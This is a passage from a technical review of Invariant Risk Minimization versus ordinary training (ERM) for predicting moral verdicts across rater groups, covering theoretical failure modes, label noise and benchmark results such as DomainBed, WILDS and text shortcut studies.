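In this failure the penalty is zero and training accuracy is higher than the stable features alone would allow. Nobody knows what accuracy the stable features allow for moral text, so a more practical check is to set one rater group aside, freeze the trained representation and fit a new classifier to that group's labels. In the example, the best classifier for the held-out group would give the sum a negative weight.

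The problem is worse for moral data because the text of a case has many incidental features, such as names, length, tone and topic. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, six language groups could rule out at most five of them. Groups that share both the labelling rule and the cases count as one environment, so splitting the language groups by age or gender doesn't help unless the smaller groups receive different cases.

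### Models that are invariant only near the training data

For neural networks, which are not linear, no number of groups is known to be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes the IRMv1 test in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each training group's environmental features, large enough to contain almost all of its cases.
2. For a case inside a ball, let the representation output only the stable features.
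3. For a case outside every ball, let it output all the features.
4. Use the ERM classifier on the result.

This predictor agrees with the best invariant one on nearly all the training data. If there are 500 environmental features and the balls' radius is 22% larger than a case's typical distance from its group's centre, the theorem implies that the two predictors differ on at most one training case in six million. The penalty is proportional to the square of the share of cases on which they differ, so it is practically zero. The number of cases needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with the number of environmental features.

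If a new population's centre is far enough from all the training centres, almost all of its cases fall outside the balls, and the predictor gives the same answers as ERM. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough in that population, the predictor is wrong about more than 97% of the cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage over ERM in this setting, because ERM would also do well on populations close to the training data.

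The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training finds it. A network would have to learn two rules and a boundary between them, which seems roundabout. But the penalty doesn't favor the real invariant rule over this solution, and if a network does learn something similar, the only sign is a sudden failure on unfamiliar text.

Whether this matters for moral data depends on the cases rather than the raters. A new population that labels the same cases as the training groups adds no new text, so every case is still inside the balls. If it labels its own cases, some will probably be outside. For example, a model trained on cases about workplaces and friendships in other countries may never have seen a dispute about a dowry, and its low penalty doesn't indicate how it would judge one.

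### Where IRMv1 and exact IRM disagree

The exact constraint requires all rater groups to have the same share of "wrong" verdicts at every value of the representation, while IRMv1 checks only one slope per group. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents a very simple problem in which this difference makes IRMv1 worse than ERM. They describe the problem as an abstract version of Colored MNIST, with one bit for the digit and one for the colour.

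In a moral version, the two bits are whether the harm is serious and whether the text contains a certain cue. Half of the verdicts are "wrong". Harm disagrees with the verdict in 10% of cases in every group, while the cue disagrees with it in 20% of cases in group 1 and 25% in group 2, so harm is the more stable and more accurate predictor. In a new group, the cue disagrees with the verdict in 90% of cases. The table gives each model's predicted chance of "wrong", converted from the original scale of −1 to 1, and its loss, which is half the mean squared error on that scale.

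| | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm with the cue | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Serious harm without the cue | 72% | 90% | 65% |
| Slight harm with the cue | 28% | 10% | 35% |
| Slight harm without the cue | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| Loss in group 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in group 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss in the new group | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the cue more than ERM does, and its loss in the new group is twice that of exact IRM. All three models' predictions still match when rounded to "wrong" or "acceptable", so relying on the cue worsens a model's confidence but not its accuracy. This matters for moral labels because researchers often want the predicted share of people who call an act wrong.

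Some algebra shows where the bad solution comes from. On the scale from −1 to 1, let $a$ be the prediction for serious harm with the cue and $b$ the prediction for serious harm without it. By symmetry, the predictions for slight harm are $-a$ without the cue and $-b$ with it. If the cue misleads in a share $\beta$ of a group's cases, the slope in that group is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

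This can hold for two different values of $\beta$ only if the terms containing $\beta$ cancel, which requires

$$(a-b)(a+b-1.25)=0.$$

One possibility is $a=b$, which ignores the cue and gives either the invariant rule or 50% for everything. The other is $a+b=1.25$, which gives $a=0.956$ and $b=0.294$, or the reverse. Its training error is lower than the invariant rule's, so IRMv1 returns it.

After the terms containing $\beta$ cancel, the equation holds for every $\beta$, so the bad solution also satisfies the penalty in any additional group of this kind. Extra groups can help only by changing which solution has the lowest training error. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 chooses the invariant rule only if the cue misleads in 29% to 71% of cases on average across the training groups, a range in which the cue is nearly useless as a shortcut.

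The same algebra explains why Colored MNIST did not reveal the problem. The equations have no solution with $a\neq b$ if harm predicts the wrong label in more than about 15% of cases, and in Colored MNIST the stable feature, digit shape, does so in 25%. The failure is therefore less likely in moral data where raters often disagree with what the stable features suggest, and more likely in collections of clear-cut cases. The 15% limit applies to squared error. With cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure when the stable feature predicted the wrong label in 5% of cases.

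A researcher can check for this failure by comparing the groups' verdicts at each predicted value. Where the model predicts 65%, the true shares are 69% in group 1 and 75% in group 2, which exact IRM would rule out. But with 1,500 labels per group, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. Another symptom is that the cue's influence grows as $\lambda$ increases, when it should shrink.

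The effect is weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original problem, but about the same loss on the counterexample. IRMv1's disadvantage on the counterexample was clearer when the network received the digit and the colour separately.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the slope. A zero slope means that, within a group, the average of score times verdict equals the average of score times predicted verdict. Both averages can vary between groups, so the condition does not compare verdicts across groups. In their small problem with one stable feature, one shortcut and two environments, the result depended on where training started, and most runs did not reach the invariant solution.

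Their alternative compares the groups directly, requiring cases with the same verdict to have the same average score in every group. They prove that a practical version removes every shortcut in linear problems with more environments than shortcuts. It also did much better than IRMv1 in their tests on images. But the alternative assumes that the groups say "wrong" equally often. In the earlier example about lying, 91% of the lies that group A calls wrong are serious, compared with 66% in group B, because the groups received different mixes of cases. The alternative would therefore reject severity, the feature both groups use.

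### Large networks and memorized labels

A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, and the penalty then disappears whatever features the network relies on. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training error is at most $\delta$, the squared slope in every group is at most

$$2L\delta,$$

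where $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change as the classifier changes. The reason is that the error can't be negative. If it were almost zero and still had a steep slope, a small change in the classifier would push it below zero.

For example, if a model gives every correct label a probability of 99.9999%, its scores have a magnitude of about 13.8 and its slope is about 0.000014. Even with $\lambda=100{,}000$, the penalty adds only 0.00002 to the loss. The model could get there by using a shortcut for most cases and memorizing the exceptions. Yoshida and Slavakis add that the danger is greatest when the training groups resemble one another, because the same shortcut then works in all of them.

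Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) show in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting the training data perfectly can prevent a method from finding an invariant classifier. They study linear classifiers with more input features than training examples, on data with one stable direction and one shortcut whose strength differs between two environments. They prove that in some settings, any method that always fits its training data with some margin will almost certainly have an error of at least 50% in the worst environment. In the same settings, a two-stage method that doesn't fit the data perfectly makes almost no errors. Some classifiers that fit all the training data are invariant, but no method can reliably distinguish them from the others.

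Disagreement between raters keeps the error on individual moral labels above zero. If seven of ten raters call a case wrong, a model that reads only the text has an average error of at least 0.61 on that case, so the bound $2L\delta$ is too loose to be useful.

Memorizing each case's share of "wrong" labels can still remove the penalty, depending on the design of the data:

- In a separate-item design, each case belongs to one group. If the model predicts the exact share of "wrong" labels that the case received, the slope is zero in every group, although the training error is far from zero.
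- In a shared-item design with individual labels, the groups' shares for a case usually differ, at least by chance, and one prediction can't match them all. Memorization therefore doesn't remove the penalty. But if the groups really share a labelling rule, what remains of the penalty is only chance.
- If the researcher reduces each group's labels to a majority verdict, the groups will give most cases the same label, which a network can fit perfectly.

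So conflicting labels on the same cases protect against this failure, as long as the researcher keeps the individual labels and the text doesn't reveal the group. The researcher can detect the failure by checking whether the penalty is close to zero on the training cases but much larger on new cases from the same groups.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Bayesian IRM accounts for uncertainty about each environment's best classifier when data are scarce, as *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains. Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope for each example before averaging rather than after. They then either give extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty or penalize differences between the environments' penalties. In their tests on simulated data and four image datasets, this did better than other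 versions of IRM.

A penalty that averages the squared slopes of individual labels would probably work badly for contested moral cases. If 70% of raters call a case wrong and the model correctly predicts 70%, the slopes average to zero, but their squares average to 0.15, which is the penalty on that case. For a correct prediction of 90%, the penalty is 0.43. Only a prediction of 50% avoids the penalty, so a large $\lambda$ would push the model towards 50% even when its predictions match the raters perfectly.

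### How much data IRM needs

A strict version of IRM treats chance differences between environments as real and discards every feature, including the stable one. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the stable feature gives the wrong label in 25% of cases in each of three environments, and IRMv1 with an unlimited $\lambda$ finds the invariant rule. They then imitated sampling variation by changing the three rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and making similarly small changes to the shortcut's rates. With these rates, the same method predicted a probability of 50% for every case.

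Moral data can be expected to show larger changes than these. With UniMoral's 1,464 choices per language, a rate of 25% has a standard error of at least 1.1 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would require about 7,500 independent labels per group. A moderate $\lambda$ allows such differences, and Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda$ with the amount of data. The failure is easy to see because the predictions for all cases move towards 50% as $\lambda$ increases.

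*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data the two methods need. It measures this by the number of examples that guarantees a good result with probability $1-\delta$, when the researcher chooses between a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of candidate models. If the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every environment, which researchers call covariate shift, ERM needs

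$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible error, where $L$ is now a limit on the loss. When there are many candidates, the formula for IRM is the same except that it has a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, IRM needs about 4% more data. Both methods then arrive at the same predictor, so IRM offers no advantage.

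IRM outperforms ERM when the label causes the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST, or when a hidden factor influences both. In these cases, ERM keeps using the shortcut even with unlimited data. IRM comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The proof requires enough environments that differ sufficiently, and it assumes the predictor is not close to zero, so it doesn't cover the collapse to 50% that Kamath and colleagues describe.

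Experiments with 1,000 to 60,000 digits agreed with the theory. When the colour depended on the label, IRM did much better than ERM. When a hidden factor linked them, IRM's error was 45% and ERM's was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two methods did about equally well when the label depended only on the digit but the experimenters kept mostly images whose colour matched the label.

Most moral datasets resemble this last version, because raters judge a finished text. If the groups share a labelling rule, the whole text has the same relation to the verdict in every group. A cue may still correlate with "wrong" because of which cases a collection includes. For example, foreign names might appear mainly in stories about crime. According to this theory, ERM will learn to ignore such a cue given enough data, and IRM won't learn to ignore it any faster. The cases that favour IRM are those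 where the verdict shaped the text, as in the earlier example of the word "callous".

### Noisy labels

Label noise is one reason to expect an advantage for IRM on moral data even so. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that random errors in the labels make ERM more dependent on shortcuts. Their argument compares how many labels two models would have to memorize to fit the training data perfectly. A model that uses the stable feature memorizes only the mislabelled cases. A model that uses the shortcut must also memorize correctly labelled cases in which the shortcut misleads, but it gets some mislabelled ones right by accident. If the shortcut agrees with the correct label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ cases and a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped, the shortcut model has to memorize

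$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more labels than the other. With 1,000 cases and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 100 labels without noise, 50 with 25% noise and 20 with 40% noise. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing labels makes the weights larger. Noise therefore removes much of the stable feature's advantage. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time, ERM did almost perfectly on the exceptions when there was no noise and got steadily worse as noise increased. More data reduced the errors.

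IRMv1 hinders memorization in a way that the bound $2L\delta$ doesn't capture. For a single "wrong" label with score $f$ and predicted probability $p$, the penalty is $f^2(1-p)^2$. This is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 50%, peaks at about 78% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 100%. A memorized label therefore incurs almost no penalty, but training has to pass the peak to memorize it. Qiao and Low find that a strong penalty reverses the direction of training on part of this path.

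On Colored MNIST without label noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As label noise increased, IRM and V-REx outperformed the others by a growing margin. With 25% noise and four times the usual amount of training, ERM and group DRO memorized the false labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

The advantage disappeared on real photographs. Qiao and Low used pretrained networks on the bird photographs described earlier and on a set of celebrity faces where the task was to recognize blond hair, which few of the men had. They either treated the four combinations of label and shortcut as environments or mixed them into two environments that differed slightly. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on the worst combination was:

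| Data and environments | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | V-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, four environments | 61.4 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Birds, two environments | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| Faces, four environments | 63.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| Faces, two environments | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |

IRM did worse than ERM in every row. V-REx did better than ERM with two environments and worse with four. IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM on four more image datasets with entirely new test environments. Qiao and Low used labelled data from the test distribution to choose among trained models, and a researcher with a held-out population would not have that data.

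They suggest several explanations, some of which probably apply to moral text as well. Pretrained networks need little further training, so they have less time to memorize false labels, and IRM's resistance to memorization helps them less. The same is true of a pretrained language model adapted to moral verdicts. The shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the right feature. In the photographs of faces, gender may be harder to recognize than hair colour, whereas in Colored MNIST the colour is much easier to detect than the digit.

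The environments may also have been too similar. The strength of the shortcut differed by ten percentage points between the training environments of Colored MNIST, but by less than two points in the two-environment versions of the photographs. For moral data, a researcher can measure this difference before training by comparing how often a suspected cue coincides with a "wrong" judgment in each group.

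## How the method compares with ordinary training

Large comparisons on images and text have found that IRM usually does no better than ERM. It does much better in some tests where a shortcut reverses between training and testing, but the result there depends on how researchers choose the penalty strength and other settings. None of these tests used moral labels.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions, including ERM, IRM and group DRO. Both researchers had also co-written the original IRM paper. Their software, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They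 trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. For each method and left-out domain they tried 20 random choices of settings, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to pick the best of the 20 models without labels from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to do this, and they compare three rules:

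1. Training-domain validation: set aside a fifth of each training domain, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on these examples.
2. Leave-one-domain-out: train once without each of the training domains, test on the missing one, and keep the settings with the highest average accuracy. Then retrain on all the training domains.
3. Test-domain validation: keep the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because it uses the data that are supposed to be unseen.

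| Rule | ERM, all seven datasets (%) | IRM, all seven datasets (%) | ERM, Colored MNIST (%) | IRM, Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the rules. IRM's small lead under test-domain validation comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average under that rule is 1.8 points below ERM's.

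The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three hidden domains, which match the three environments of the original experiment. When the domain with mostly reversed colours is hidden, colour predicts the label better than shape does on the remaining data. Training-domain validation therefore favours settings that let the model use colour and discards those that made IRM ignore it. A model that scored 73% in each of the other two domains and 10% in the reversed one would average 52%.

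Leave-one-domain-out validation can't help much either. With one of the three domains hidden and another left out for validation, the model trains on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

A researcher who holds one population out of a moral dataset would have the same problem. If a prejudice helps predict verdicts in all the training groups, a model that uses it will outperform the invariant model on any test on those groups. To see the invariant model's advantage, the researcher would need labels from a population without the prejudice.

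Researchers disagree about which rule for choosing a model is best when the hidden domain can't be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation gave better results than leave-one-domain-out (for ERM, 67.0% versus 63.8%). But most of this difference comes from Colored MNIST, and it shrinks to 0.8 points on the other six datasets. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reached the opposite conclusion with simple linear models, whose complexity is easier to control. They point out that accuracy on new examples from familiar domains overestimates accuracy in new domains. Their argument seems stronger for moral labels, because the purpose is to predict the verdicts of new groups. If one of UniMoral's six languages were hidden, leave-one-group-out would hold out another for validation and still train on four.

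### Comments and reviews

DomainBed contains only images. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets, including two of ordinary text, whose domains arose naturally, such as different hospitals. IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets it was tested on. The largest gap was on microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, where IRM reached 8.2% accuracy and ERM 29.9%.

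The exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Its domains are eight demographic groups, such as religious groups, that the comments mention. Worst-group accuracy was 56.0% for ERM, 66.3% for IRM and 70.0% for group DRO. *WILDS* attributes IRM's gain to its implementation, which samples the minority domain out of proportion to its size. This gives those examples more weight, so an ERM model with the same weights might have gained as much.

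The other text dataset, in which the task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, is closer to the case of rater groups. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists 7,676 reviewers, each a separate domain. Reviewers may differ in how many stars they give for the same degree of satisfaction, just as raters differ in severity, but unlike most moral raters, they wrote the texts themselves. The measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, which means that 90% of reviewers get better predictions. ERM reached 53.8% and IRM 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs for both. ERM's average accuracy over all reviewers was 71.9%, so some people's ratings are much harder to predict than others', and the invariance penalty did not improve accuracy at the tenth percentile.

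*WILDS* chose the settings on other unseen domains, such as reviewers who appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. It found that this worked at least as well as training-domain validation. The difference from DomainBed may come from the number of domains, since results on a few unseen reviewers out of thousands predict results on other reviewers better than results on cartoons predict results on photographs.

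### From artificial to natural shortcuts in sentence pairs

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested how IRM's advantage changes as the data become more realistic. Their task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts for this task. For example, a second sentence containing "not" is more likely to be labelled a contradiction, so a model can do fairly well without reading the first sentence.

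The first experiment used a toy version of the task in which each "sentence" was a single letter, and the second followed from the first if the letters were the same. An extra letter at the end matched the label in 80% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. Flipping some of the training labels made the extra letter a better clue than the real rule. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 85% in training and 0% in the test. IRM scored 75% in training and 100% in the test, as the theory predicts.

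In the next experiment, they added an artificial marker to real sentences and trained BERT on them. Each of the three labels had its own marker, and the marker matched the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in the other. They also trained BERT without markers to find out how well a model that ignored them completely would perform.

| Share of test examples with the correct marker | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | BERT trained without markers (%) |
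|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33% | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0% | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM had lost. BERT can label about 90% of the examples correctly from the sentences alone, while the marker is right only 80% of the time on average. ERM therefore relied on the marker only to a limited extent and lost less accuracy than in the toy experiment.

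The last experiment used shortcuts that were already in the data. Because they couldn't add or remove these at will, Dranker and colleagues first trained a model that saw only the second sentence. The shortcut agreed with the label on examples this model got confidently right and was misleading on those it got confidently wrong. They then mixed the two kinds of example in different proportions to create the training environments. On examples where the shortcut was misleading, IRM reached 65.1% accuracy and ERM 62.6%. On examples where it helped, IRM's accuracy was six points lower than ERM's. For a second shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share, IRM's gain on misleading examples was 1.5 points, less than half the standard deviation between its own runs.

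Neither gain carried over to two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose similar shortcuts. IRM did about as well as ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts in those tests differed from those that varied between their training environments. A model trained to ignore one kind of bias may therefore still rely on a closely related one.

The misleading examples were also harder for the annotators, who agreed with one another much less on them than on the rest, so low accuracy on these examples is partly a result of doubtful labels. Something similar is likely with moral verdicts, because cases where a common rule of thumb gives the wrong answer, such as a lie that protects someone, often divide raters.

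IRM did best when the dataset was large and the shortcut was strong and appeared in most examples. For word overlap, it beat ERM only at the largest size tested, about 245,000 examples. On smaller datasets, some IRM runs collapsed and did little better than guessing. This could be a problem for UniMoral, which has only 8,784 choices. A collapse is easy to notice because accuracy is also poor on the training groups, but a researcher has to train several models to be reasonably sure of getting a usable one.

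### Three sources of shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues report much larger gains for IRM on text. They froze a small relative of BERT, with about 66 million parameters, and trained only a final layer that weights the model's 768 outputs. ERM and IRM therefore used the same features and differed only in how they weighted them.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers had found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article was about, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. For each task, Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts in three ways:

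- The label generates the shortcut. They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- A hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted word. The word was a slightly less reliable sign of the hidden factor in one environment than in the other.
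- Selection creates the shortcut. They added nothing to the texts but picked mostly those in which an existing feature matched the label, for example long romances and short thrillers.

In the test, each shortcut pointed the wrong way. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM and then of IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews (%) | News (%) | Films (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
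| A hidden factor | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

When the shortcut reversed, IRM was between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. On new texts that resembled the training data, it was between 2.2 and 11.7 points less accurate in every combination. Whether IRM is worth using therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. For book reviews with a shortcut generated by the label, IRM gains 55.5 points if the shortcut reverses and loses 5.6 if nothing changes, so it has higher expected accuracy when the chance of a reversal is above about 9%. In the other combinations, this threshold lies between 4% and 36%. IRM would be less attractive if the shortcut only became weaker in the new population.

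IRM's gains under selection have two possible explanations. The theory described earlier predicts no advantage for IRM when the shortcut comes only from which cases a collection includes, but it assumes that selection leaves the relation between the whole text and the label unchanged. The researchers selected texts partly by their labels, which can change that relation. A frozen encoder with one trainable layer may also be too simple to capture the real relation, in which case ERM would use the shortcut to compensate even with unlimited data. Most moral datasets don't select cases by the verdicts they received, so the first explanation usually wouldn't apply to them.

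Label errors explain part of the contrast with the small gains Dranker and colleagues found. Without added errors, ERM scored 80.7% on news articles with a shortcut generated by the label, and IRM scored 67.7% to 80.9%, depending on penalty strength. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRM stayed between 76.6% and 80.5%. Moral labels are also noisy, which counts in favour of IRM.

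Grunenwald and colleagues' evidence for IRM is weakened by how they chose the penalty strength. They compared four values of $\lambda$ by accuracy on data with the reversed shortcut, which amounts to DomainBed's oracle selection. The exact value made little difference in most cases. But IRM did worse than ERM on familiar data in all nine combinations, so a researcher who used training-domain validation to choose between the two methods would have picked ERM every time.

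The search over $\lambda$ also casts some doubt on the results for hidden factors. ERM beat the best version of IRM by one to three points in all 12 hidden-factor comparisons, although the accompanying text says that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM. The search averaged over two strengths of the shortcut, so its figures need not match the main results, but the reversed ranking needs an explanation and the paper gives none.

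### Biographies and actors' names

Inserted words are an artificial shortcut, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used about 400,000 short biographies labelled with the person's profession and gender. They paired a profession whose biographies were mostly of men with one whose biographies were mostly of women, such as physician and nurse. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the typical gender for their profession, and in the test data nobody did. The model wasn't told anyone's gender but could infer it from names and pronouns. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM, and IRM did better on every pair.

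The gain was larger when the two professions were hard to tell apart. For the five most similar pairs, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. Words such as "album" or "patients" easily distinguish a rapper from a nurse, so a model gains less from using gender. By analogy, shortcuts in moral data should cause the most errors in hard cases, where the facts only weakly predict the judgment.

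The researchers could build these environments only because they knew gender was the shortcut and had a record of it for each biography. They could also have trained ERM on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, which would have made gender useless as a clue, but they didn't test this. IRM's best results on text all come from environments that researchers built around a shortcut they already knew. Rater groups, by contrast, are like the natural domains in *WILDS*, since nobody arranges them so that one particular prejudice varies.

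The shortcut in the final test was an actor's name, which has a meaning of its own. In 5% of the film reviews, an actor's name was replaced with Morgan Freeman's if the review was positive or Adam Sandler's if it was negative. This pairing held 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test sets were the original reviews, reviews with the matching name and reviews with the misleading name.

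| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost when the name misleads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 18.6 |
| IRM, $\lambda=10$ | 74.5 | 14.6 |
| IRM, $\lambda=50$ | 73.2 | 8.2 |
| IRM, $\lambda=100$ | 70.4 | 4.9 |

A stronger penalty made the model less sensitive to the names, but at $\lambda=100$ accuracy on the original reviews also fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The names still lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on average, and this figure also combines two opposite effects. Freeman's name in a negative review lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while Sandler's name in a positive review raised it by 5.1, so the model had started to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good film. This resembles the earlier derivation in which IRMv1 replaced a small prejudice against foreigners with a bias in their favour. Researchers who test a moral model by changing the names in its cases should therefore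 check the result for each group as well as the average.

### Evidence from larger language models

No published study seems to have compared IRM with ERM on a current large language model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested a related question by fine-tuning two models that process both images and text, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images where an obvious clue is misleading. The more kinds of misleading clue the training set contained, the better the models did on kinds they hadn't seen, and the worse they did on ordinary images. Varied examples thus had much the same benefit and drawback as an invariance penalty, but didn't require dividing the data into environments.

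*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes language models on sentence pairs and measures whether the versions that do well on one unfamiliar test also do well on others, after correcting for their accuracy on familiar data. The same measurement would be useful for models of moral judgment, because good results on one held-out population may poorly predict results on the next. For example, the gains that Dranker and colleagues found disappeared on independent tests.

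### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) points out that benchmark averages show that ERM does well but not why. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM had looked weaker in earlier studies mainly because its networks were smaller and its settings less carefully tuned. They also altered the training images at random, for example by changing or removing their colours. This teaches a network to ignore whatever the alteration changes, so random alteration can remove some shortcuts without a penalty term. The equivalent for moral text would be swapping names or nationalities at random, which requires knowing in advance that they are irrelevant.

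Most of the networks in DomainBed were also pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that such pretraining may leak information about the supposedly unseen domain. The objection applies even more to moral text, because a language model's training data probably includes much writing by and about any population a researcher could hold out. Pretraining helps both ERM and IRM, but it leaves less for IRM to correct.

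Another explanation is that the penalty makes the model more stable across domains but raises its error in familiar domains too much. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, divide the error in a new domain into the error in familiar domains and the gap between the two. Suppose a penalty shrinks the gap from 20 points to 15 but raises the error in familiar domains from 10% to 18%. The error in the new domain then rises from 30% to 33%. Sener and Koltun found this pattern in the *WILDS* results for CORAL, a method that penalizes differences between domains in the average and spread of a network's features. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but lower accuracy in new domains on seven of nine. They report that other methods show a similar pattern.

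To remedy this, they apply the penalty only as far as it doesn't raise the training error. This improved several methods on *WILDS*, but they acknowledge that it makes no sense where doing well in familiar domains conflicts with doing well in new ones. Colored MNIST is such a case, because ignoring colour raises the training error from about 15% to 25%. A prejudice that most training groups share would be another, because a model can drop it only by predicting those groups' verdicts less accurately.

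Li and colleagues offer a more general account, in which methods succeed or fail according to how they balance fit to the training domains against the complexity of the model. They prove an upper limit on the average error in new domains that holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Besides the training error and the model's complexity, it contains the term

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

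where $n$ is the number of training domains. With $\delta=0.05$ and five languages, this term is 1.8, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. Getting the term down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 rater groups. Such limits are usually far too pessimistic, but this one makes clear that collecting more labels from the same few groups doesn't replace collecting them from new groups.

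The third explanation is that the benchmarks are at fault. On many of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new domains, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If models were relying on harmful shortcuts, some of the most accurate ones should do badly in new domains. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern appears because the shortcuts in these benchmarks don't change in ways that would hurt a model relying on them. On this view, ERM does better than IRM because the tests leave out the situation IRM was designed for. Salaudeen said in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use.

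Averaging can also hide such failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found groups of similar examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. These groups sometimes covered more than half of the test set. Groups that large are hard to dismiss, even though a search for exceptions will always turn up some by chance. This is a reason to report a moral model's accuracy by topic as well as for the whole held-out population.

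The results on Colored MNIST and on text fit the criticism of the benchmarks, since IRM's large gains all occur where a shortcut reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) shows that performance depends heavily on the choice of domains. After a second domain with reversed colours was added to Colored MNIST, the methods tested did almost as well in their worst domain as in a typical one. Adding another domain with the usual colours did not have this effect. A moral dataset would likewise benefit more from one group in which a suspected prejudice runs the other way than from several groups that share it.

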